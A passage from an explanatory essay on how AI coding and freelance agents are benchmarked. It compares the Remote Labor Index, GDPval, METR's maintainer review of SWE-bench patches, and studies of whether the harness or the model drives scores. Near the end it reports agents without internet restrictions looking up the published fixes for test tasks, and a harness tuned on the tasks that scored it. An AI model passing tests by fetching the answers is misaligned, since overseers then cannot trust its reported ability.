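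Some of the early failures look preventable with a better setup. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments from about 400 evaluations, often giving one piece of work several labels. About 46% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% was inconsistent, such as a house that looked different from one picture to the next. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes, an error that a harness would have caught by checking the length of every file before submitting.

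Many of the other failures happened because agents could not check their work by looking at it or trying it out. The agent that fixed the hotel's billing bug could run a test and see a 2 where it expected a 3, but an agent that draws a floor plan has to look at the drawing and notice that a wall is in the wrong place. The models of 2025 were bad at this. They already did well on some projects that needed only code or text, such as interactive charts and written reports, and on some audio and image work.

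This may help explain why the score more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The newer model improved much less on FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark in the same Anthropic table, rising from 56.3% to 69.9%. Its score on a chart-reading test rose from 44.8% to 73.4%, and Anthropic describes it as its best model for 3D design, hardware and animation. The index contains a lot of work of that kind. Better vision can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scores 71.0% on the same chart test but only 20.8% on the index. The jump is probably better evidence of progress in design work than of a doubling in programming ability.

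The score also counts a $50 job the same as a $10,000 one. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. If agents still do best on the cheaper projects, a score of 41.3% would represent less than 41.3% of the freelancers' pay.

### Why GDPval gave a much higher level

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also compares AI work with human work. It concluded in October 2025 that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. In the same month, by contrast, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed 97.5% of its projects.

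GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Its tasks come from the work of professionals who average 14 years of experience. Experts compare a model's product with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators know which version is the professional's and use it as the reference.

Blinding probably explains little of the difference, even if evaluators are harder on work they know an AI produced. The files that agents submitted to the index in 2025 were often empty, broken or far too short, and a blinded judge would have rejected those too. The scoring rules are also similar, since both are based on whether the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

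The tasks differ much more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, while their projects run from the brief to the finished product. Their projects also take people more than twice as long, on average, as those in earlier comparable benchmarks. An agent has more chances to make a mistake on a long job. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole project right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), assuming that the failures are independent and nobody repairs them.

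Both results can be true, because a model may write a memo as well as an expert and still be unable to deliver the finished product that the memo describes. GDPval's scores rose when models were given more context, more reasoning effort or a more elaborate harness. The models of 2025 are long out of date, so the comparison is now mainly useful for showing how much the choice of task matters.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

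METR asked whether a project would accept an agent's fix that passes the SWE-bench tests. This question is narrower and closer to a programmer's daily work. In most open-source projects, contributors propose changes as pull requests, which others review. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge the change into the code.

In a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 tasks, and 265 of those patches had passed the tests. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

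The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50% (34 / 68). Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

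Some rejected patches were only badly written, because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not solve the reported problem even though they passed every test. The mix of these problems varied by model. The share of acceptable patches barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the older model now failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

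METR's study measured a fairly weak setup, so it doesn't show that agents can do only half of what the tests suggest. The agents had a single attempt and saw no comments, whereas a human contributor who submits a clumsy fix gets comments and tries again. An agent could correct many of the style problems in minutes once somebody pointed them out. METR expected better prompts and more elicitation to solve many of these problems, and explicitly did not present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

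But the conditions were also easy in some ways. METR told the maintainers not to penalize agents for leaving out new tests, which many projects require. The original fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about whether maintainers would accept a large change.

The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and METR warned that later ones might perform differently. They probably do better, since code quality was already improving and a good harness can give the model a project's rules, but how much better is unclear. Across the five models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would suggest a widening gap, but this result depends on GPT-5. Among only the models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so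 it could easily be zero or reversed.

I would therefore treat "half" as a figure for the agents of 2024 and 2025. It still matters for reading newer scores, because even when an agent scores 99% on automatic tests, maintainers might send back many of the passing patches.

### Deciding what is worth doing

In freelance projects and bug fixes, someone else has already decided what needs doing. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also includes tasks in which the model has to make some of those decisions. In one, the model designs a new way of evaluating AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

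The same report also has a more encouraging result, which is hard to reconcile with the first. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The bar may be too low to ensure that a design is useful, so a design could be competent without being one METR would want to run. Either way, the models have improved but still trail the experts.

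When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some hard software tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks. A programmer with these weaknesses could be very good at building what a team asks for but still need a colleague to decide what to build.

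More recent models may have narrowed this gap, but the evidence is thinner than for coding. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, but limited that judgment to verifiable tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that an expert has to read every answer, and experts do not always agree.

### Small samples, disagreement and cost

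With 240 projects, Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% could be off by about 6 points in either direction through chance alone. Its lead over the other models is much too large to be due to chance. The order of the models below it is uncertain because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart.

METR's maintainer study has a less visible version of this problem. The 68% acceptance rate for human fixes comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would then score between 42% and 62%, instead of 50%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

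The 68% also reflects disagreement among reviewers. A maintainer of the same project had already accepted every one of those human fixes, yet the new reviewers sent back about a third of them. They rated most of the fixes as nearly ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

Agreement looks far better in the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept an agent's work, but nearly all of the work failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). When evaluators judged which of two agents had done better, with ties allowed, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, though they seldom favored opposite agents. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using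 more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict. That is enough to spot an empty file or a childish drawing, but it may not be enough to find a subtle fault in work that took a professional 11.5 hours, and agents now submit more work with subtle faults. Longer reviews would add to an already heavy workload. At the current pace, three verdicts on each of 240 projects take about 137 hours for one agent, and comparing five harnesses with three runs each would take more than 2,000 hours of evaluators' time.

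OpenAI offers an automated grader that avoids most of that cost for the 220 public GDPval tasks. Mazeika and colleagues decided in 2025 that automated graders were not yet good enough for their projects, because an evaluator has to open unfamiliar files, use the product and notice what is wrong with it, which are largely the same skills that the agents lacked.

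## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Many programmers believe that the harness matters more than the model. Teams have tested this directly by giving one model the same tasks in different harnesses. They report gaps in pass rate ranging from less than one percentage point to more than 50.

Much of that range arises because some harnesses were poorly connected to the test, some were general assistants rather than coding tools, and many teams ran each combination only once. Among well-known coding products with a working connection, the gap is usually under 5 points, although one product can cost several times as much to run as another.

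### From retrieved files to agents

Researchers first tested models on SWE-bench without giving them tools. A search program picked files that looked relevant, and the model received them with the bug report and wrote its whole fix in one reply. The hotel's programmer did much the same by hand in the chat window. SWE-agent, released in 2024, let the model open files, edit them and run commands. Guo and colleagues credit it with the first experimental evidence that a better interface can substantially raise a model's SWE-bench score.

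Early agent harnesses also differed a lot in how many tasks the same model solved with them. In results that Guo and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. Agentless gives the model less freedom, taking every bug through the same fixed steps of finding the faulty code, writing a repair and checking it. GPT-4o probably did better in Agentless because it was poor at deciding what to do next.

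The gaps between harnesses are smaller for later models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in OpenHands, which is far more elaborate. Different teams produced these scores with different settings, so they are only roughly comparable. But a smaller gap makes sense, because a model that already plans and checks its own work has less to gain from a harness that does this for it.

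### Evidence that the harness matters a lot

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model. They cite Opus 4.5's results on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where it solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and sixth-best models in the standard harness. Both Opus 4.5 scores come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

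Public scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, vary even more. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across harnesses was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness.

Zhang and colleagues also built three harnesses and ran three models twice in each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries, no compaction of the conversation and no checking. The full harness made the model check each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised the score by 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 and by 8.5 points each for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. Changing the model within one harness changed the score by at most 5.0 points.

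This design was likely to produce a large harness effect because the team chose models close together on a leaderboard and a minimal harness that lacked features most products have. Even in the full harness, GPT-5.4 solved only 63.5% of the tasks, while Guo and colleagues list it at 78.2% on the whole benchmark in mini-SWE-agent. The choice of tasks and a 50-step limit may explain some of that difference. Still, the experiment probably compares weak harnesses with somewhat better ones, while a buyer chooses among good ones.

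*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through six harnesses on 106 tasks, only 22 of them in software engineering. Averaged over the models, the best harness scored 76.2 and the worst 52.4. The score multiplies how much of the task the agent completed by marks that another AI model gives for how it worked, so this 23.8-point gap isn't a difference in pass rates, though people quote it as one. The scores for completion alone are still 21.6 points apart, so the marks aren't the main cause of the gap. Chance isn't the main cause either, because each harness's average covers 848 runs.

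The largest reported differences between harnesses on programming tasks come from Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026). In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, they tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and similar harnesses on 350 real bug reports in eight programming languages. In the first version of the study, the gap in pass rate between the best and worst of five harnesses was 12.5 points with the model GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash.

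Zheng and colleagues also connected OpenClaw to the benchmark in two ways, with GLM 5.1 as the model both times. OpenClaw solved 19.1% of the tasks with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. The grading program accepts a fix only as a patch, a file that lists exactly which lines to change. With the minimal connection, the model had to write the patch itself in its final reply, and one wrong line number could make it unusable. With the full connection, the model edited the project's files as usual and a program produced the patch. The 54-point gap therefore comes mostly from how the patch was produced, and the 19.1% could easily be mistaken for a measure of OpenClaw's programming ability.

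### Using a rerun as the yardstick

An agent's results can vary between runs of the same setup, because a model's output is partly random and a small difference early in a run can change what the agent does later. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points. If two harnesses differ by 5 points after one run each, the difference may be due entirely to chance.

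In a study published in October, Liu and Han compared the effect of each change of harness with the differences that appeared when they reran the same setup. They used Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source OpenCode, all as their makers ship them. They ran seven models in each harness, six from Chinese companies plus Claude Opus 5.5, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. The agents had no internet access.

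All seven models attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had judged that each task would take a person at least an hour. The table gives the number solved in each run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
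| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each harness has the highest pass rate on two of the seven models, and two harnesses tie for the highest on the remaining model. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses' pass rates are within 1.5 points of one another.

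The HY4-Preview row shows why the reruns matter. In the first run, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode, a lead of 11 percentage points. In the second run, each of the three harnesses solved 24 tasks.

Four of the models also attempted another 445 tasks, enough to detect much smaller differences. Four models and three pairs of harnesses give twelve comparisons, and in eight of them the 90% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points on average, and the interval excludes an average difference of more than 2. This is surprising because Claude Code has file tools, long instructions and automatic compaction, whereas mini-SWE-agent has little more than a command line.

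With Opus 5.5, Claude Code led the other two harnesses by about 2 points on the larger set, though the true lead could be anywhere from about 0 to 4. It had no lead on the 45 hard tasks, even though Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model.

Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. So if the hotel's programmer moves to a new harness and it fixes a bug that the old one didn't, a second try in the old one might have worked too.

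Liu and Han found that changing the harness affected which files agents edited little more than rerunning the same setup did, while changing the model affected it more. They measured the overlap between the files edited in two runs on the same task, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed.

### Two exceptions

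With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the larger set, while Claude Code solved 78.2% and mini-SWE-agent 79.3%. The gaps of 8 to 9 points are too large to be explained by chance. OpenCode limits the length of a single response, and 34 of its runs ended when the model hit that limit in the middle of its reasoning; 33 of those runs failed. Claude Code also cut off long responses from this model, but then told it to continue. Raising OpenCode's limit recovered only some of the tasks, and the improvement was not statistically significant, so the limit is a likely but unconfirmed cause of the gap.

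The other exception favors OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average lead of 14 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret. The study makes 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, so one or two would probably look impressive by luck, and on the larger set the same model and harnesses were less than 2 points apart. But the lead did appear again in the rerun.

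Someone who had tested only Qwen3.8-27B would have advised against OpenCode, but someone who had tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on hard tasks would have recommended it.

Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on two other kinds of work. On spreadsheet editing, the intervals rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On data analysis, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the other.

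### How big a difference has to be

A short calculation shows which differences deserve attention. Suppose two harnesses attempt the same n tasks. Most tasks come out the same way in both, and these have no effect on the difference between the pass rates. Each remaining task moves the difference up or down by 1/n. If a share d of the tasks changes outcome, and chance alone decides in which direction, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

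√(d / n)

With Liu and Han's d of 0.13:

- For 45 tasks, √(0.13 / 45) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 points.
- For 445 tasks, √(0.13 / 445) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points.

As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least two standard errors before anyone takes it seriously, which is about 11 points on 45 tasks and 3.4 points on 445. The 11-point gap that vanished for HY4-Preview was at that threshold.

A test also needs enough tasks to detect a real difference. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 445 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points. With 45 tasks, it would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points.

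Many published gains are smaller than this. One company advertises that its harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with the same model. If tasks change outcome as often as they did for Liu and Han, a benchmark would need about 900 tasks for a 2.4-point gain to equal two standard errors (0.13 / 0.012² ≈ 903), and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

Even a large test can mislead if it is run only once. The three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correcting for multiple comparisons. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

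### Other studies that found small gaps

In February 2026 METR checked whether its own fairly simple harnesses had led it to underrate models. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in a basic loop of acting and looking at the result. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in a harness that generates several actions at each step and takes the best-rated one.

The commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, did no better. METR randomly resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons for each sample. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than the basic loop in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance, and Codex had a longer one than METR's harness in only 14.5%. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens in case it had been running out, but the result barely changed.

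METR describes its test's connections to the two products as rough and thinks minor changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, could bring moderate gains. It also notes that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did. But Opus 4.5 is the same model that gained 9.5 points from Claude Code on the SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, so that gain doesn't extend to every kind of task.

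Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi) on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, which solved 84.1% of tasks in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues also found that the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest came from the same model and harness doing better or worse on particular tasks from one run to the next. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could do little to improve their results.

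Zhang and colleagues said that an experiment on long tasks would count against their view if it used models of similar ability and the model made more difference than the harness. Dan and colleagues' study comes close to this. Its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the harness usually matters more, but they don't clearly refute it because one of the three models, Inkling, is noticeably weaker than the other two.

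In *Agents' Last Exam*, a 2026 benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, scores also varied less across harnesses than across models. They spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because twelve scores will usually span a wider range than five and most of these came from single runs.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Scores differed between harnesses by at most 2 points with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 8 points with MiniMax M2.5. With only 50 tasks, even the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

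Harnesses also change over time, so Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, all with the same model, on 50 tasks. They found no significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed, though the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few percentage points. Liu and Han found something similar with Claude Opus 5, which solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 in a current one. The old release cost less than half as much to run and didn't turn on the model's extended reasoning by default.

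### Similar results at different prices

Cost differs more between harnesses than the pass rate does, but the size of the difference also depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that a run in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference within the noise. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the most expensive harness cost only 3% more than the cheapest, and with Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks it cost 8% more.

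One of three causes of these differences is the fixed text that a harness sends with every call to the model, mainly instructions and tool descriptions. This text is about 16,600 tokens long in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash took about 88 steps per task in Claude Code, so the fixed text alone added up to about 1.5 million tokens per task (16,600 × 88), compared with about 66,000 over 80 steps in mini-SWE-agent.

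The harnesses also keep different amounts of the conversation, and Claude Code seems to re-send the model's earlier reasoning. The same model takes more steps in some harnesses than in others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. The history grew with every step, so the harness with the shortest instructions used the most tokens.

Providers charge less for text that they have just processed, which reduces these effects. Repeated text costs 29% of the full price with GLM-5.3-Flash but only 3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

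Other teams also report large differences in token use and cost between harnesses. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. In a revised version of their study, Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through 350 tasks in seven harnesses. The total cost ranged from $12 to $99 depending on the harness, and the one with the highest pass rate cost $36.

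Vats and Golev report the largest difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose (1.15 million and 28,000, both with Qwen 3.6 Plus). That ratio is probably too high. Goose solved 48% of its tasks and took about 18 turns on each, which works out to about 750 tokens per turn (28,000 × 0.48 / 18). An agent normally re-sends its instructions and history on every turn, and even mini-SWE-agent's very short instructions take up 800 tokens. Goose's count may leave out repeated text that OpenCode's includes, and Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in counting may contribute to the gap.

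### Why the results disagree

The table compares the studies of programming and command-line tasks. The last column shows the result of the formula above for each study, assuming that 13% of outcomes change and each harness is run once.

| Study | Tasks | Runs of each pairing | Largest gap on one model (points) | Rough standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, first version | 350 | 1 | 27.4 | 1.9 |
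| Zheng and colleagues, revised | 350 | 3 | 24.3 | 1.9 |
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | 45 | 1–3 | 14.4 | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, own experiment | 100 | 2 | 13.0 | 3.6 |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 445 | 1–2 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 1 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Dan and colleagues | 642 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

Noise can explain Vats and Golev's 8-point gap but not the largest gaps. Even if 40% of the outcomes had changed between two of Zheng and colleagues' harnesses, the standard error would be only 3.4 points, an eighth of the gap they first reported. Liu and Han are right that most studies lack reruns, but Zheng and colleagues ran everything three times for their revised version and still found a gap of 24.3 points.

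The choice of harnesses explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. Liu and Han compared established coding agents, while Zheng and colleagues compared mostly general-purpose ones, some of which may work poorly for programming. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of SWE-bench tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness.

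Faulty connections between a harness and a test can also be mistaken for harness effects, and they are often less obvious than OpenClaw's unusable patches. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, which fails when the test has no internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. When they left it out, OpenCode's score with one model fell by 11 points on the hard tasks, though with only 45 tasks, some of that drop may be chance. Dan and colleagues had to repair some of their test environments before Pi and OpenCode would install.

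Internet access can distort a comparison in the other direction. Before Liu and Han cut the connection, the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 runs. They passed 96% of the runs where they did, compared with 71% of the runs that never went online. A harness with a good web tool would therefore score higher even if it didn't help the model program better. This could have affected scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro, but it's a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.5's 9.5 points, since Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 runs.

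Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness. In Zheng and colleagues' revised study, the gap was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but about 10 with the newer and stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Inkling, the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three models, had by far the largest gap. *Harness-Bench* found the same pattern, according to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a later study of harnesses across different kinds of task.

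Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because a model that solves 97% of the tasks in one harness can't gain much in another. But Opus 5.5 left seven to nine of the 45 hard tasks unsolved in each run, and no harness did much better than the rest.

Some harnesses do well on a leaderboard because somebody tuned them to it. Meta-Harness, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 its 76.4% on Terminal-Bench, improves a harness automatically by trying out changes. Zheng and colleagues followed the method's original setup and tuned the harness on the same tasks they used to score it. They warn against treating its gains as a fair win over the other harnesses. Such gains may be real for those tasks but much smaller on other projects.

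Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained further on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. This is a good reason to try a model in its own maker's product, although the measured benefit for large commercial models is small so far. Opus 5.5 gained at most about 2 points from Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, about the same as in the other three.

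For a team choosing among the main coding agents, the harness is unlikely to make up for a weaker model. A team that builds its own harness, or connects a model to a new environment, faces a greater risk because a single fault in that setup can affect the score more than any choice of model. A low score is therefore a reason to read the logs before judging the model.

### What a test without a user leaves out

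In all these experiments the agent works alone. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking on the work and correcting it, and METR gives this as one reason why the two products did not beat its simple harnesses. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by writing a short report and offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of a four-step plan and found that its solution wasn't very good. A person watching could have told it to start again, but it was working alone and submitted the solution anyway.

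A lot of the work on a commercial harness is for the user. The harness may ask before deleting a file, show each change in a readable form, or let the user interrupt and undo. These features earn no points on SWE-bench, and some would lose points. If an agent stopped to ask whether a hotel counts nights in London time, the run would end there as a failure, even though that is the right question to ask.

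Two harnesses with the same pass rate can also leave the user with different amounts of work. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode and OpenHands both solved half of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks. Vats and Golev classified six of OpenHands' solutions as plausible but wrong, and none of OpenCode's, so an OpenHands user would have more reason to check every answer. OpenCode had more turns in which it neither changed a file nor ran a new command, averaging two per task, and a user watching the screen has to wait through them. The numbers are small, and some of those turns may have been useful thinking.

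A harness that scores 2 points lower could therefore be better to work with if it has the model ask a good question before starting and makes the changes easy to check. Researchers would have to time programmers using both harnesses to find out.

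## Which parts of a setup change the result

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ in dozens of ways, so even when they solve the same number of tasks, some of their features may help while others hurt. To measure the effect of one part of a setup, researchers change it and keep the rest fixed. Several parts matter a lot when the model is weak or resources are limited, but much less when a strong model has ample resources.

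### Shortening the history

When a long job fills the context window, the harness can make room by elision, which cuts old tool output, such as a file the agent read forty steps ago, down to a short stub. It can instead have the model summarize what has happened so far.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a form of elision on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with eight minutes per attempt. Once the prompt fills half the context window, the harness keeps the four newest tool results whole and trims older ones to their beginning and end, removing more as they age. It also prompts the model to try a different approach if it keeps repeating a failing command, and it prevents a few predictable command mistakes. The control keeps the full history and stops the run when the window is full.

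| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With a full history, the model solved 59 fewer tasks at the narrowest window than at the widest, and shortening the history made up 29 of that difference. This comparison is rough because Lewis ran the three windows at different times. But the gain at 20,480 tokens is solid, and three other models also solved more tasks there with the same rules (from 22 to 53, from 32 to 54, and from 16 to 25, though the last increase could be chance).

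The narrowest window is so small that Claude Code's fixed instructions alone would fill four-fifths of it. The control is also weak, because it stops where Claude Code and OpenCode would compact the conversation. Lewis tested the whole package at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of elision from that of the warnings about repeated commands. But the package didn't improve results in the wide window, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the extra room.

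Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared several methods of shortening the context, using Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters). On SWE-bench Verified, managing the context raised the average pass rate by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 points at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. The gain shrank mostly because fewer unmanaged runs overflowed the larger windows, with the share falling from 79% at 32,000 tokens to 9% at 128,000.

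The choice of method mainly affected cost. The cheapest method on average was to cut old tool output first and summarize only if the history was still too long. Fan and colleagues also tried storing the removed text and giving the model a tool to retrieve it, but in more than half of the settings with that tool, the model never used it. An agent that loses the line about UTC from the hotel's code can usually read the file again.

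### Special tools or a plain command line

An agent can read, search and edit files using only a command line. Many harnesses add a separate tool for each action, which makes the action simpler to request and lets the harness check it. For example, Fan and colleagues' editing tool blocks changes to any file the agent hasn't read, and reports syntax errors after each edit to a Python file. The table shows what happened when the team removed the separate tools.

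| Model | Verified, all tools | Verified, command line only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, command line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model kept calling tools that had been removed, which ended two-thirds of its runs on Terminal-Bench. The largest model did slightly better without those tools. It combined several operations into one command, which cut its cost per task on Verified from $2.33 to $1.11.

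To do well with only a command line, a model has to be good at using one, and a high overall score doesn't guarantee that. Mistral had the highest score on Verified with all the tools but lost 23 points with only a command line, because a third of its runs ended before it had edited anything. It lost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work already happens in a command line.

Claude Opus 5 seems to depend little on either its file-editing tools or the command line. In Claude Code it normally solved 35 or 36 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks. Without the file-editing tools, it solved 36 in one run and 37 in another. Without the command line, it couldn't run tests but still solved 34. It wrote about twice as much reasoning per task in that run, perhaps to work out what the tests would have shown.

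I find this the most surprising result in the component studies, because running code is supposed to be an agent's advantage over a chat window. With only one run on 45 tasks, the study could have missed a real loss of several points, and the model may remember some of these old public fixes. Still, Opus 5 might well have found the hotel's UTC setting just by reading the code.

### Plans, and two models sharing a job

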